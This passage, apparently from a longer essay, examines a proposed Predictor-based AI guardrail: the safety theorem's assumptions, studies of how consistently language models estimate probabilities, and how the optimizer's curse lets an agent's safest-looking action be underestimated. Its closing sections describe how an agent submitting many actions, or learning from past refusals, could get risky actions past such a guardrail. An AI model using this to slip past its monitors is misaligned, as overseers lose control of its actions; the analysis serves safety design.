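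Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem does not assume independence. But the tiny number depends on that assumption, which is no safer here than it was for two identical pumps. A network that generally underestimates slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. They also acknowledge that R could be much larger if the dangerous errors have little effect on the training loss. Underestimates of rare harm do have little effect on it, so it is important that the design requires extra training on questions about harm.

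The argument that C is small relies on how the system learns. Training would never reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world, so it would not directly favour dangerous Predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. Researchers could test for this by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. The search would disprove the argument's assumptions if it found many, but it could not prove them.

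The theorem covers Predictors that act as if they had a hidden goal. It excludes errors that come only from too little data or computing power, such as a network failing to account for theory 2. It also does not cover hazards to which the posterior assigns too little probability, and Bengio and colleagues have to assume that small risks from many separate answers do not add up to a large one.

They also argue that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never make a confident prediction where the posterior is uncertain. This follows easily from the assumption that the Predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all the questions it will face. The exceptions could still include the few questions on which a disaster depends.

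The paper reports no working system. LawZero (2026) described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and said it proposes experiments to test them. Later announcements concern resources. In July, LawZero (2026) said that donated computing from Nvidia would be essential for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). In late November, LawZero's *Research* page still listed no results from a trained Predictor.

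### How well language models estimate probabilities

Until such a Predictor exists, the easiest way to get a quick estimate of risk is to ask an ordinary language model. Its answers are well calibrated if events it assigns a probability of 2% happen 2% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. But a guardrail must also distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. If 10 out of 1,000 proposed actions are harmful, a model that assigns every action a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help in choosing which to block.

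*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven language models obey the law of total probability. Each question came with records, such as the inspection log of a faulty machine. In separate conversations, each model estimated the probability of an event, the probability of each possible latent state, and the probability of the event given each state. Potash then compared the model's direct estimate of the event's probability with the sum of its conditional estimates, weighted by its state probabilities. Every question had a correct answer, so the test measured accuracy as well as consistency. The gaps and errors in the table are averages in log-odds.

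| Model | Gap between direct answer and weighted sum | Error of direct answer | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 1,100 |

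The two most consistent models had average gaps of less than two percentage points. Their errors were larger than their gaps, so they were often consistently wrong. An error of 0.34 would turn a true probability of 50% into about 58%, and an error of 0.73 into about 67%. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

When the records stated every number, all seven models were almost perfectly consistent on the simpler questions. They did worse when the records used words like "usually", and worst when the models also had to combine several linked claims. Gemini's average gap on those questions was 0.64 and Haiku's was 0.80. People who ask about the risk of a real action will usually have to rely on similarly vague evidence.

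A large gap is a useful warning because anyone can measure it without knowing the right answer, and in every model, answers with larger gaps tended to have larger errors. Asking again in different words and averaging the answers should help a model like GLM, whose gaps came mostly from sensitivity to wording. It would help less with Gemini, whose gaps persisted however Potash worded the question.

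These results also matter for the Explainer, because they show that averaging over latent states can give a worse estimate than answering directly when the states are badly estimated. On the questions where Gemini was most inconsistent, the weighted sum was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time. For Haiku and DeepSeek, the weighted sum had the larger average error on such questions. DeepSeek's mistakes were mainly in the probabilities of the latent states.

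*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that language models violate Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning. Reasoning removed most of the problem. The models then calculated nearly exact posteriors in cases with a simple formula and stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. When they could also write and run code, they could approximate posteriors that have no simple formula. Models with these tools can therefore do the arithmetic in the drug example, but coming up with theory 2 and deciding how much weight it deserves is harder.

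How one reads a probability from a model also matters. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives the example of a model that could say a patient needs "urgent review" or "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing. With one prompt, the phrases have probabilities of 45% and 15%; with another, they have 20% and 40%. The total is 60% both times. Dixon adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then adjusts the totals using cases where the correct posterior is known. In tests on two models, using market reports and simulations, this worked better than asking the model to state a number. Rewording the evidence changed the estimates little, but the order of the evidence still mattered.

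None of this shows that language models can estimate the risks of actions. Potash's closest test of this was only five questions about the probability of an outcome if someone imposed a treatment. The models did well, but they had a table with all the necessary counts. Potash also left out questions with true probabilities below 10% or above 90%, whereas a guardrail may have to distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000. Dixon's adjustment needs cases with known answers, which are scarce for rare harms.

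Checking calibration at such low risks takes a lot of data. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 actions a risk of 0.1%, but the true risk is three times as high. There is still a 20% chance that at most one of the actions will cause harm, and the model would then look well calibrated.

### Choosing the action that looks safest

Even estimates with no overall tendency to be too low can mislead someone who uses them to choose between actions. Suppose an AI agent considers 100 possible actions, and each has a true risk of 2%. A guardrail estimates the risks with independent errors that follow a bell curve on the natural logarithmic scale, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5. That is roughly the size of the errors in Potash's test, although those were for much more common events. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average,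 so the action that looks safest will have an estimated risk of about

2% × exp(−2.5 × 0.5) = 0.57%.

Its true risk is still 2%. In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse. The option with the best estimate tends to be one whose estimate is too optimistic. The effect grows with the number of options. With 10 actions, the lowest estimate would typically be about 0.93%, and with 1,000, about 0.40%.

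A guardrail with a limit of 1% would correctly block any one of these actions 92% of the time. But if the agent can submit all 100, at least one will almost certainly pass.

The curse comes from errors in the approximation. Exact posterior probabilities would not produce it, because actions with a posterior risk of 0.57% have an average risk of 0.57%, even when they are picked for having the lowest figure on the list. One way to correct for the curse is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior for the risks of such actions. If the true risks are all 2%, every estimate should move to 2%. If they vary around 2% as much as the errors do, each estimate should move about halfway to 2% on the logarithmic scale, so an estimate of 0.57% becomes about 1.1%.

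This correction requires knowing how large the errors are and how much the true risks vary, which are both hard to learn when harm is rare. It can also fail badly if a few errors are much larger than the rest. Suppose a guardrail misses a serious hazard in one action in 100, and reports a risk of 0.1% when the true risk is 20%. A set of 100 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one such action, which will probably look like the safest in the set. Moving its estimate halfway back to 2% on a log scale raises it only to about 0.5%, roughly a fortieth of the true risk.

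Another correction is to choose an action with one estimator and check it with a second. If their errors are independent, the second estimate for the chosen action will be centred on the true 2%. If the errors have a correlation of one half, the second estimate will typically be about 1.1%. Two networks trained on the same data may well miss the same hazards, and then the second check adds little. The curse also returns if the agent keeps submitting new actions until one passes both checks.

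A designer could instead lower the limit as the number of options grows. To have a 95% chance of blocking all 100 of the actions with a 2% risk, the designer would have to lower the limit from 1% to about 0.39%. The guardrail would then also block about 70% of actions with a true risk of only 0.5%.

All these calculations assume that the agent does not know where the guardrail's errors are. An agent that can learn from past refusals may find the errors much faster than by chance, and no correction based on the average size of the errors can account for that. Bengio and colleagues exclude questions designed to fool the Predictor from their safety argument.
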